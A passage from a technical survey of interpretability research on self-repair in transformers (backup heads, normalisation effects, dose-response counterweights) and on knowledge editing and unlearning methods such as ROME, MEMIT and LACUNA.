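The formula also covers only attention layers and MLPs, but an ablation can change $\sigma$ as well. Rushing and Nanda later found that this rescaling alone offsets a noticeable part of the loss.

These results make it harder to decide which component is responsible for an answer. In the example of Suzy and Billy, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have thrown his and broken the bottle anyway. An attention layer that takes over when an earlier one is removed is like Billy. McGrath and colleagues suggest that philosophical work on actual causation, which deals with such cases, might help.

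Automated searches that rank components by total effect place some of the most important ones too low. The ranking still carries some signal because the offset is usually incomplete.

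## Whether backup components switch on or were already at work

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B by comparing runs with and without a certain attention layer. The comparison doesn't show what happens between those two conditions. A later component may have been idle until the earlier one failed, or it may have opposed the earlier signal all along and had less to oppose once that signal was removed.

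Suppose we weaken an earlier head's output in steps and record how much a later component adds to Italy's logit. The numbers are invented.

| Share of the earlier output left | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component with a threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Component with a straight-line response | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The component with a threshold does nothing until more than half of the earlier output has been removed. The other always adds 0.8 because of other information in the prompt and subtracts up to 0.8 in proportion to the earlier output, so the two amounts cancel in the intact run. An ordinary ablation provides only the values in the first and last columns, where the rows are identical.

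If the backup component responds only once the change to the earlier component's output passes a threshold, that would mean the model has a spare mechanism it doesn't use in normal runs. A linear response would mean the connection between the two components is active in every run, and one could detect it by changing the earlier output slightly.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The idea of a backup component comes from the circuit Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small. The model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, attend from the final token to "Mary" and write that name. When Wang and colleagues disabled them, other heads began to write it, and eight of these are called backup name movers.

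*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this response again. The three name movers directly contributed 2.52 logits to the correct name's lead over the other name, but removing them lowered that lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. The paper's figures for direct contributions to the lead show where the offset came from.

| Heads | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
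| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The paper concentrates on the backup heads, but the other 133 heads offset slightly more of the loss. As a group, they lowered the right name's lead in the intact model and raised it after the removal. The group includes two heads that Wang and colleagues called negative name movers because they work against the right name. One of these is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues described, which has less to suppress when no name mover is writing "Mary". So in this one ablation of a small circuit, some heads compensate by doing more of the name movers' job and others by opposing the right name less.

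The model depends on the backup heads once the name movers are removed. Removing the eight backup heads alone caused a drop of 0.30 logits and removing the three name movers alone caused a drop of 0.28, but removing all eleven caused a drop of 1.30. The drops from removing each head separately add up to only 0.67.

Rushing and Nanda report that on general text the backup heads sometimes move names themselves, although the term "backup" suggests that they normally do nothing. They also move names when given the vector that the name movers normally read. That vector has not yet passed through the name movers, so it still contains whatever indicates that a name is needed.

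### Self-repair of single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda asked how widespread self-repair is outside this one task. They resample-ablated individual heads in several model families, for most models on a million tokens of the Pile, the collection of texts on which Pythia was trained. For each head and token they calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

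where the first term is the change in the correct next token's logit and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. Unlike the compensatory effect that McGrath and colleagues measured, this difference also includes the response of the final normalisation.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens to which they contributed most. It occurred even in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Attention and MLPs run in parallel in that model, so a head in the last layer has no other component after it. Only the final normalisation, the division by $\sigma$, can respond to its removal. With $\sigma'$ for the value after the ablation, the logit changes by

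$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The output of a head that strongly promotes the right token tends to point the same way as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. Then $\sigma'$ is smaller than $\sigma$, and dividing by $\sigma'$ instead enlarges everything that remains. For one head of Pythia-160M, this happened on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

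The effect can be large because the rescaling multiplies the whole logit. Suppose Italy has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second −0.51, so Italy loses 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no head or MLP has changed its output. But the rescaling also raises competitors' logits. If Albania has a logit of 12 and gets nothing from the head, Italy's lead falls from 3 to 2.55, compared with 2.5 without the rescaling. Normalisation therefore restores much more of Italy's logit than of the model's preference for Italy.

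Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get this figure, because the raw ratios were often extreme. Elsewhere they give 30% as an upper figure for a different quantity, normalisation's share of the self-repair. They recommend reading the number as a sign that the effect matters, not as a precise measurement.

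They give no overall share of the repair for MLP neurons, because small changes in the set-up would have altered it. They found that a few neurons in the last MLP often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The neurons differed between prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and their effects partly cancelled out.

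Self-repair was also imperfect, since ablating most heads still lowered the logit on average, and noisy, since the offset for the same head varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the offset exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism.

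Rushing and Nanda also suggest, more speculatively, that the vector each layer receives is a rough guess and that the layer reduces its remaining error. Several heads might then be able to move a name, and the first to do so would leave less error for the others to correct. Some heads behave as this idea predicts. When Rushing and Nanda added one GPT-2 Medium head's output back into its own input, the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. But other heads reinforced themselves in the same test. Rushing and Nanda also report informally that heads that copy repeated sequences don't seem to undergo self-repair.

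### Removing the main heads first

Gong and colleagues use a method called co-ablation to find backups. They remove each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model that already lacks the name movers, and measure how much the output probabilities change each time. A head's score is the increase from the first measurement to the second. Subtracting the first measurement keeps heads that always matter from ranking high.

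The score ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best of the standard attribution methods tested on the intact model did so 67% of the time. The score's result depended on which heads were removed first. Removing other sets of three heads instead, at similar depths and with similar damage, lowered it to 40%, which is below chance.

Removing the name movers while holding the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model lowered the right name's lead by a further 0.57 logits, so the backup heads' response helps cause the repair. Normalisation explains little of this response, because the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when $\sigma$ was held fixed throughout the model.

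Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until the ablation activates them. But when they removed the name movers gradually, the averages for the backup heads showed no sign of a switch.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a backup head's output relative to the intact run | 1.000 | 1.038 | 1.077 | 1.114 | 1.150 |
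| Further loss from removing a backup head | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

Both rows rise in almost equal steps, as in the invented straight-line example. The first quarter of the removal produces about a quarter of the response. But these are averages over heads and prompts, and many abrupt switches at different levels of removal can average to a straight line.

The evidence for co-ablation is weaker outside this circuit. For four kinds of attention head in GPT-2 Small, the scores agreed with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

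### Varying the signal by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues designed their experiments to find the shape of the response. In their main task, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. The statements come in pairs, one true and one false, that differ only in the attribute. In each model they identified one or two MLP neurons, the core, that account for a little over half of the verdict.

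For a given statement, let $a$ be a core neuron's activation and $a'$ its activation on the other statement of the pair. They set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

The dose, $\lambda$, sets the neuron's value. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the opposite statement. At $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between the two and favours neither verdict.

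At each dose, they then replaced the activation of one later neuron, or of one direction in which a head or MLP writes, with its value on the other statement. The resulting fall in the right verdict's lead is that unit's contribution, $E$. They fitted

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

A unit with a negative $\gamma$ contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. A unit with a positive $\gamma$ passes the signal on.

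Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has a fitted $c$ of −0.39 and a $\gamma$ of −0.40. It lowers the right verdict's lead by 0.79 logits in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core is neutral, and it has almost no effect when the core has the opposite value. Neutralising the core therefore produces 0.40 logits of apparent repair, even though the neuron still lowers the right verdict's lead.

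A component with a negative slope can still help the right answer, because $c$ can be positive. One attention direction in layer 22 of the same model has a $c$ of 0.30 and a $\gamma$ of −0.08. It counteracts the core's signal but still adds 0.22 to the right answer in the intact model.

The straight lines, fitted at $\lambda$ = 1, 0 and −1, predicted most of the variation at the two doses halfway between. This is good evidence against one common threshold, but slight curves fitted those points considerably better, and the responses flattened out beyond $\lambda = -1$. The fits used averages over several hundred statement pairs, so thresholds that vary from pair to pair could have gone unnoticed. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers chose units that write words such as "true" and "fake".

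Two further results support the idea that the connections exist before any intervention. The slopes were larger for units whose input weights line up with the direction in which the core writes, and one can calculate this alignment without running the model. The strongest counterweights also responded in the same way in versions of the models without instruction tuning.

An ordinary ablation can also overshoot the intended dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement corresponds to $\lambda = -4$, which is far past the false statement's value of −1, even though the experimenter meant only to remove the signal. The dose also differs for every pair. In GPT-2 Small, replacing one name mover's output with its average gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs.

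Ahmad and colleagues argue that uncontrolled doses explain the irregular results of earlier studies. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, but Ahmad and colleagues don't test it on ordinary text. Normalisation remains a separate cause. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked, but swapping in a value from another statement need not shorten the vector as deleting a component does, and they accept that normalisation matters for deletions.

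### The same heads in both studies

Both papers examined the name-completion circuit, and their conclusions about it seem opposed. Ahmad and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of two name movers toward the values for the other name. Ten heads from the published circuit are in later layers, so this change can affect them. Seven of the ten responded reliably and almost linearly, all with negative slopes. Five of those seven are backup heads. The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the steepest slope among the backup heads was −0.13.

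These results fit the measurements by Gong and colleagues well. In both studies, the backup heads contribute gradually more as the name movers contribute less, and much of the response comes from a head that works against the right name. As a group, the backup heads already add 0.57 logits to the right name's lead in the intact model. They seem to do the same job as the name movers all the time, and to do more of it when earlier components have done less.

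Even a completely dormant backup can follow the linear law. Gong and colleagues use one in a proof that measurements of single components in the intact model can miss a backup. If $q$ is the name movers' signal, 1 when present and 0 when removed, and $b$ is the backup's activation, the output depends on

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

The backup's part, $(1-q)b$, is zero when $q = 1$. If $q$ can take intermediate values, the backup's part rises linearly as $q$ falls. The coupling exists in the intact model but is visible only when $q$ changes. Real backup heads are easier to spot. Checking which heads tend to be active together with the name movers in the intact model finds them almost as well as co-ablation does (93% compared with 94%).

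The results for head 6 in layer 10 are harder to reconcile. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. Gong and colleagues also removed a third name mover, but that can't explain the discrepancy, because that head is also in layer 10 and heads in the same layer can't affect each other. The discrepancy must come from the different replacement values or ways of measuring a contribution. When Ahmad and colleagues used another rule for choosing the later head's replacement value, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

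The disagreement between the papers is therefore mainly about the word "recruitment". Both sets of data support recruitment in the sense that a head becomes more important after others fail, but neither supports it in the sense that the head starts to work only then.

Neither task consists of recalling a fact, such as the Colosseum's country. In one, the right name is in the prompt, so the heads only have to copy it. The other, judging whether a statement is true, does require stored knowledge, but the experiment varies the signal for "true" or "false", which the model may compute after it has recalled the fact.

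### A task without a strong backup

Some circuits seem to have no effective replacement. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied whether models expect a person or a thing as the next word. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm. They searched GPT-2 Small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for the connections between components that produce this distinction.

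The circuits contained 7–13% of all connections in three of the models and 1.7% in Qwen 3 4B. Yet removing only the 20 most important connections destroyed more than 90% of the effect in every model, while removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. Punzo and colleagues then deleted either these 20 connections or the whole circuit and searched again among the remaining connections, but found no strong backup.

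This counts against the idea that models have a spare circuit for every task. But the core relies heavily on the first MLP, which prepares information for many later components. Removing its connections may disable backups along with the main circuit, much as removing a first-layer head in Qwen2.5 broke factual recall. The search could also miss a response spread thinly over many components, as in the MLP neurons that Rushing and Nanda examined. Like name completion, this task also doesn't involve recalling a single stored fact.

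### Measuring the response in factual recall

A decisive test would weaken one source of the answer in small steps. In Pythia-2.8b, this could be L17H2, the subject head that promotes Italy after the Colosseum prompt. At each step, the experimenter would record how much every later component contributes to Italy, Albania and Rome, keeping prompts separate because averages can hide thresholds. The small steps near the intact state matter most, because a component already connected to the source would respond to them immediately, while a dormant one would respond only after the signal had fallen much further. A second set of runs with $\sigma$ held fixed would separate these responses from the effect of rescaling.

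The shape of the curve would still not show whether the model stores the fact in a second place. Suppose a later head contributes 0.8 more to Italy when L17H2 is silenced. The experimenter could stop that head from attending to the Colosseum's tokens. If the extra 0.8 disappears, the head was probably reading Italy from those tokens. If it remains, the head may have been suppressing Italy and now suppresses it less, or it may be reading a copy of the fact that another head moved to a later token. Also blocking attention from the later tokens to the subject would help distinguish these two possibilities.

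Applying the same steps to a relation head would show whether later components restore Italy specifically or only countries in general. Italy would keep its lead over Albania only if they restore Italy specifically.

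## Edits to one layer that override a fact without erasing it

Removing a component often leaves the model's answer unchanged because other components still support it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that this makes it odd that researchers can reliably change an answer by rewriting a single MLP layer. If several pathways lead from "Marie Curie discovered" to "radium", one would expect the untouched ones to keep producing "radium" after an edit promotes "krypton" at one layer.

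Editing one layer can override a fact partly because an edit can add as much to a competing answer's score as necessary, while an ablation can remove only what a component contributed. In the earlier example, Italy had a score of 10 and Albania 6. If an edited layer adds 8 to Albania's score, Albania leads by 14 to 10, although every pathway to Italy still works. Later layers may offset some of the 8, but an editing method that checks the model's final output can add more to compensate.

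### How ROME and MEMIT write a new answer

ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, changes the second weight matrix of one MLP. This matrix, $W$, turns the MLP's internal activations $k$ into its output $Wk$. ROME treats the activations at the subject's last token, $k_*$, as a key that identifies the subject. It searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and then changes the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

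$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ describes how keys vary over a large body of text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the edit shifts the output by a fraction of $v_* - Wk_*$. This fraction depends on how similar $k$ is to $k_*$ and should be small for unrelated subjects. ROME replaces what this one layer writes for the subject and leaves the weights of all other layers unchanged.

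MEMIT spreads the change over several neighbouring layers and can write many facts at once. Both methods overwrite a fact with a new answer and are not designed to leave the model without one.

### Where tracing locates a fact and where edits work

In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on causal tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing also predicts which layer to edit for an individual fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one at nine different layers. With $p$ for the new answer's probability before the edit and $p'$ for its probability afterwards, they measured success as

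$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and this score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect there. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. No attention layer follows the last layer to carry a change from the subject to the final token. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the contrast between that layer and the rest.

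But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, where success varied more. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of that variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the goals was erasure, which meant lowering the probability of "Spain" as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid without supplying a replacement. Tracing was no more useful for erasure. This goal is closer to deleting a fact than ROME's usual task is, but the experiment measured only the model's output, not whether the fact could be recovered.

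Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing finds where a model carries information about a fact during a normal run, which may not be the best place to change the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer might then override information that the model gathers over five or ten other layers.

### One mask for many edits

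Holmov and colleagues looked for something that different edits have in common. They trained a mask $K$, a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix $\hat{W}$, and multiplied the two entry by entry:

$$\hat{W} \odot K$$

In the mask, a one keeps the edited weight and a zero removes it. The researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits covering ten relations, inserting the matching edited matrix for each example, and tested it on 1,700 other edits. The training objective favored masks that made the original answer more likely than the new one, removed no more than about 10% of the weights, and kept the output close to that of the unedited model. For MEMIT, they wrote 1,000 facts at once, trained the mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on another 1,000 facts.

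| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Original answer preferred again | Original top prediction restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The third column compares only two answers, such as "radium" and "krypton", and the higher-ranked of the two may not be the model's top answer. Before masking, GPT-2 XL ranked the original answer higher after only 0.2% of ROME edits. On ten relations not used to create the mask, masking reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama.

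The mask sets weights to zero instead of restoring their earlier values, and in GPT-2 XL only 18% of the weights it removes are among those that ROME changed most. Some of the reversal may therefore come from weakening the layer's output in general. The masked model also predicts ordinary text less well than the unedited one. Its perplexity (lower is better) is 25.7, compared with 17.8 for the unedited model and 44.5 for the edited model without the mask.

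In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Their conclusion that edits need the masked weights holds for most edits, but not for the 38% that still succeeded. The experiment also tested only edits at this layer, so it doesn't show whether ROME could succeed by editing a different one.

### Overattention

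Holmov and colleagues split the answer's logit into contributions from each layer to find out how the edits work. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed 4.55, about 35 times the baseline of 0.13. Later attention layers also contributed much more than usual, while later MLPs behaved much as they did for the original fact. In Llama, the edited layer's contribution rose only modestly, but attention contributions jumped in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed most of these increases in GPT-2 XL and eliminated the late jump in Llama.

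They attribute this to what they call overattention, in which the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal and later layers attend to it too much. The original answer is still encoded in the model, but it no longer reaches the output.

The strength of the new answer in GPT-2 XL fits this account. The unedited model gave the original answer a mean probability of 0.045, whereas the ROME-edited model gave the new answer 0.866. Llama's probabilities are poor evidence that the new answer dominates. The corresponding figures rose eightfold, from 0.0000246 to 0.000196, but a token with a probability of 0.02% is unlikely to be the model's top prediction. Since editing changed Llama's top prediction on almost every prompt, the measured tokens may not be the forms in which Llama usually gives these answers.

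The evidence for excessive attention is also indirect. An attention layer's contribution to a logit depends on which positions its heads attend to and on the information at those positions. ROME puts the new answer into the vector at the subject's last token, and only attention can carry it from there to the final token. Any successful edit at that position should therefore increase the attention layers' contributions, even if every head attends as before. Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work that found excessive attention scores on edited subjects, but that work treated those scores as a cause of side effects on other facts.

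### Interrupting the original answer or outweighing it

Hochman and colleagues suggest instead that an edit succeeds because it intervenes at a stage that the subject's representation has to pass through, regardless of where the model stores the knowledge. They did not edit any weights to test this, but it fits their finding that the answer nearly always depends on the subject's vectors at the end of a route.

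The GPT-J results are evidence against a strict version of this idea, in which an edit works only at a layer that the fact needs. ROME worked at nearly every layer tested, and it seems unlikely that each fact needs all of them. It even worked at layer 25 of 28. By then, earlier attention layers have presumably copied much of the original answer to the final token, so a successful edit has to outweigh that answer, not just prevent its retrieval. The results better fit a looser version, in which an edit can enter the subject's vector at any layer that attention still reads from.

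The two explanations overlap, since one is mainly about where an edit can work and the other about how it overrides the original fact. They still make different predictions, which one could test by running an edited model with every head's attention weights fixed at their values from the unedited model. If the model answered "radium" again, the change in attention would be essential to the edit. If it still answered "krypton", the new content of the subject's vector would be enough.

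Another test would measure the remaining contribution to the original answer, "radium", at the final token. An edit that interrupts a necessary stage should sharply reduce this contribution, while an edit that only outweighs the original answer would leave it roughly intact and add a larger contribution to "krypton". Overattention would have an intermediate effect, because heads that attend more to the new signal attend less to other positions. A third test would edit each fact both at layers on its route and at layers it can skip, using changes of equal size. Only the account of Hochman and colleagues gives a reason to expect edits at layers on the route to work better.

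### Overwriting facts where the model looks them up

If ROME leaves the original fact in the model, changing a different set of weights might remove more of it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) chose weights by the stage of recall they contribute to. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and Google DeepMind's data on athletes and their sports. The accuracy of simple classifiers that predicted an athlete's sport from the model's activations rose rapidly between about layers 2 and 8, so Guo and colleagues treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage.

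They needed another method for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into three classes. They first patched single connections to find the components that write the answer directly to the output. They then looked for the MLPs that affect the answer through those components, and treated those MLPs as the lookup stage.

The overwriting experiments fine-tuned only the chosen weights until the model gave a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Other terms in the training loss preserved the remaining facts and the model's ability to predict ordinary text. For comparison, other runs trained either the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing or all the weights in the model.

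All of these edits worked about equally well on the prompt used in training. But when the researchers asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question, the models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than any of the others.

To test relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. Accuracy recovered to as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing, but only to about 20% after edits at the lookup stage. Guessing among three sports would give 33%, so the models edited at the lookup stage still tended to give the wrong sports they had learned. The overwriting was therefore durable, but this doesn't prove that the true sports were erased.

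The advantage is also less clear over simpler choices than over causal tracing. Training all the weights, all the MLPs or a random selection gave competitive results in the relearning test. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the facts returned with any method, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

After edits guided by causal tracing, the classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly in some early layers. After edits at the lookup stage, they detected the new sport earlier and more consistently. This is direct evidence that an edit can change the output while the original fact remains readable inside the model, although these edits used fine-tuning, not ROME.

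Guo and colleagues argue that causal tracing selects weights involved in extracting the answer, so another question format can still reach the fact. Their weight counts support this only weakly. When they switched off individual weights to change CounterFact answers, the method based on causal tracing removed similar shares of the weights in extraction heads (0.11%), extraction MLPs (0.15%) and lookup MLPs (0.13%).

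Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts the immediate success of an edit. The positive result for the lookup stage does not contradict their findings, because it concerns how well an edit survives a new format or retraining, and the best choice of weights came from a method other than causal tracing.

### Deleting facts without supplying a new answer

Guo and colleagues also ran a deletion experiment, training the models to stop answering "basketball" for all basketball players. The table shows how often the models still gave that answer.

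| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random selection | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% |

(Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching.)

The attribution-patching result clearly shows that a model can fail to recall a fact on one prompt and still recall it on another. Choosing the lookup MLPs gave a large improvement over either tracing method, but a much smaller one over training everything.

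Even 11% is hard to interpret as forgetting. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so a model that had lost the facts and guessed evenly would pick basketball 25% of the time. A lower rate suggests the model had learned to avoid the word. The training allowed this shortcut because every basketball player was in the set to forget, so avoiding "basketball" would not harm any of the sports facts the model had to keep.

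*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) tests deletion differently, by examining the weights directly. In two open models, it identifies parameter vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use when the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

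### Deleting facts planted in known weights

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which weights hold a fact, so an attempt to delete it may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong weights. Two studies avoided this problem by using facts that the researchers had planted.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used questions about fictitious authors. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on the facts to keep, then taught each model the facts to forget by updating only a random 10% of the vectors from which its MLPs build their outputs. Finally, they tried to delete those facts by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

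Training the right vectors gave no reliable advantage with any of four unlearning methods (every p-value was above 0.3). In a further test on Llama, Lee and colleagues trained each set of vectors to make the MLP outputs match those of the model that had never learned the facts. The wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones. Changing one part of a model can therefore compensate for a fact planted in another, much as a ROME edit at any of many layers can override a fact. The study measured how well the methods balanced forgetting some facts with keeping others, but did not test whether the forgotten facts returned after retraining.

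Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did include such a test in *LACUNA*. They planted the personal details of invented people in scattered weights of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then checked whether deletion methods changed those weights. They ranked the weights by how each method changed them. The method's score is the probability that a weight holding the data ranks above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

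AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, scored 0.500. MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to update, scored at most 0.501. SimNPO, which doesn't restrict its updates to particular parts, scored 0.512 to 0.516. A method given the true locations scored about 0.91.

For the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then asked for the deleted ones up to 200 times. The models leaked many of the deleted email addresses after AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after the method with the true locations. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as that method did, despite changing mostly the wrong weights.

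The method with the true locations also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so location may not explain all of its advantage. Lee and colleagues kept the objective the same but did not test relearning. An experiment that did both would show whether precise deletion lasts longer. Despite their near-chance scores, the methods might still find the right layer in an ordinary model. In *LACUNA*, the data sat in weights scattered at random across nearly all layers, whereas early MLPs seem to do much of the lookup in models that learn facts naturally.

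Researchers can avoid the search by confining knowledge to chosen weights during the original training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a model trained this way needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to recover the removed knowledge, the same as a model whose training data had been strictly filtered. Recovery took only 50 steps after RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted material. Confining knowledge during training does not help with models that have already learned a fact in the usual way, but Boglioni and colleagues recommend it for sensitive data because ordinary training may never store a fact in one place.
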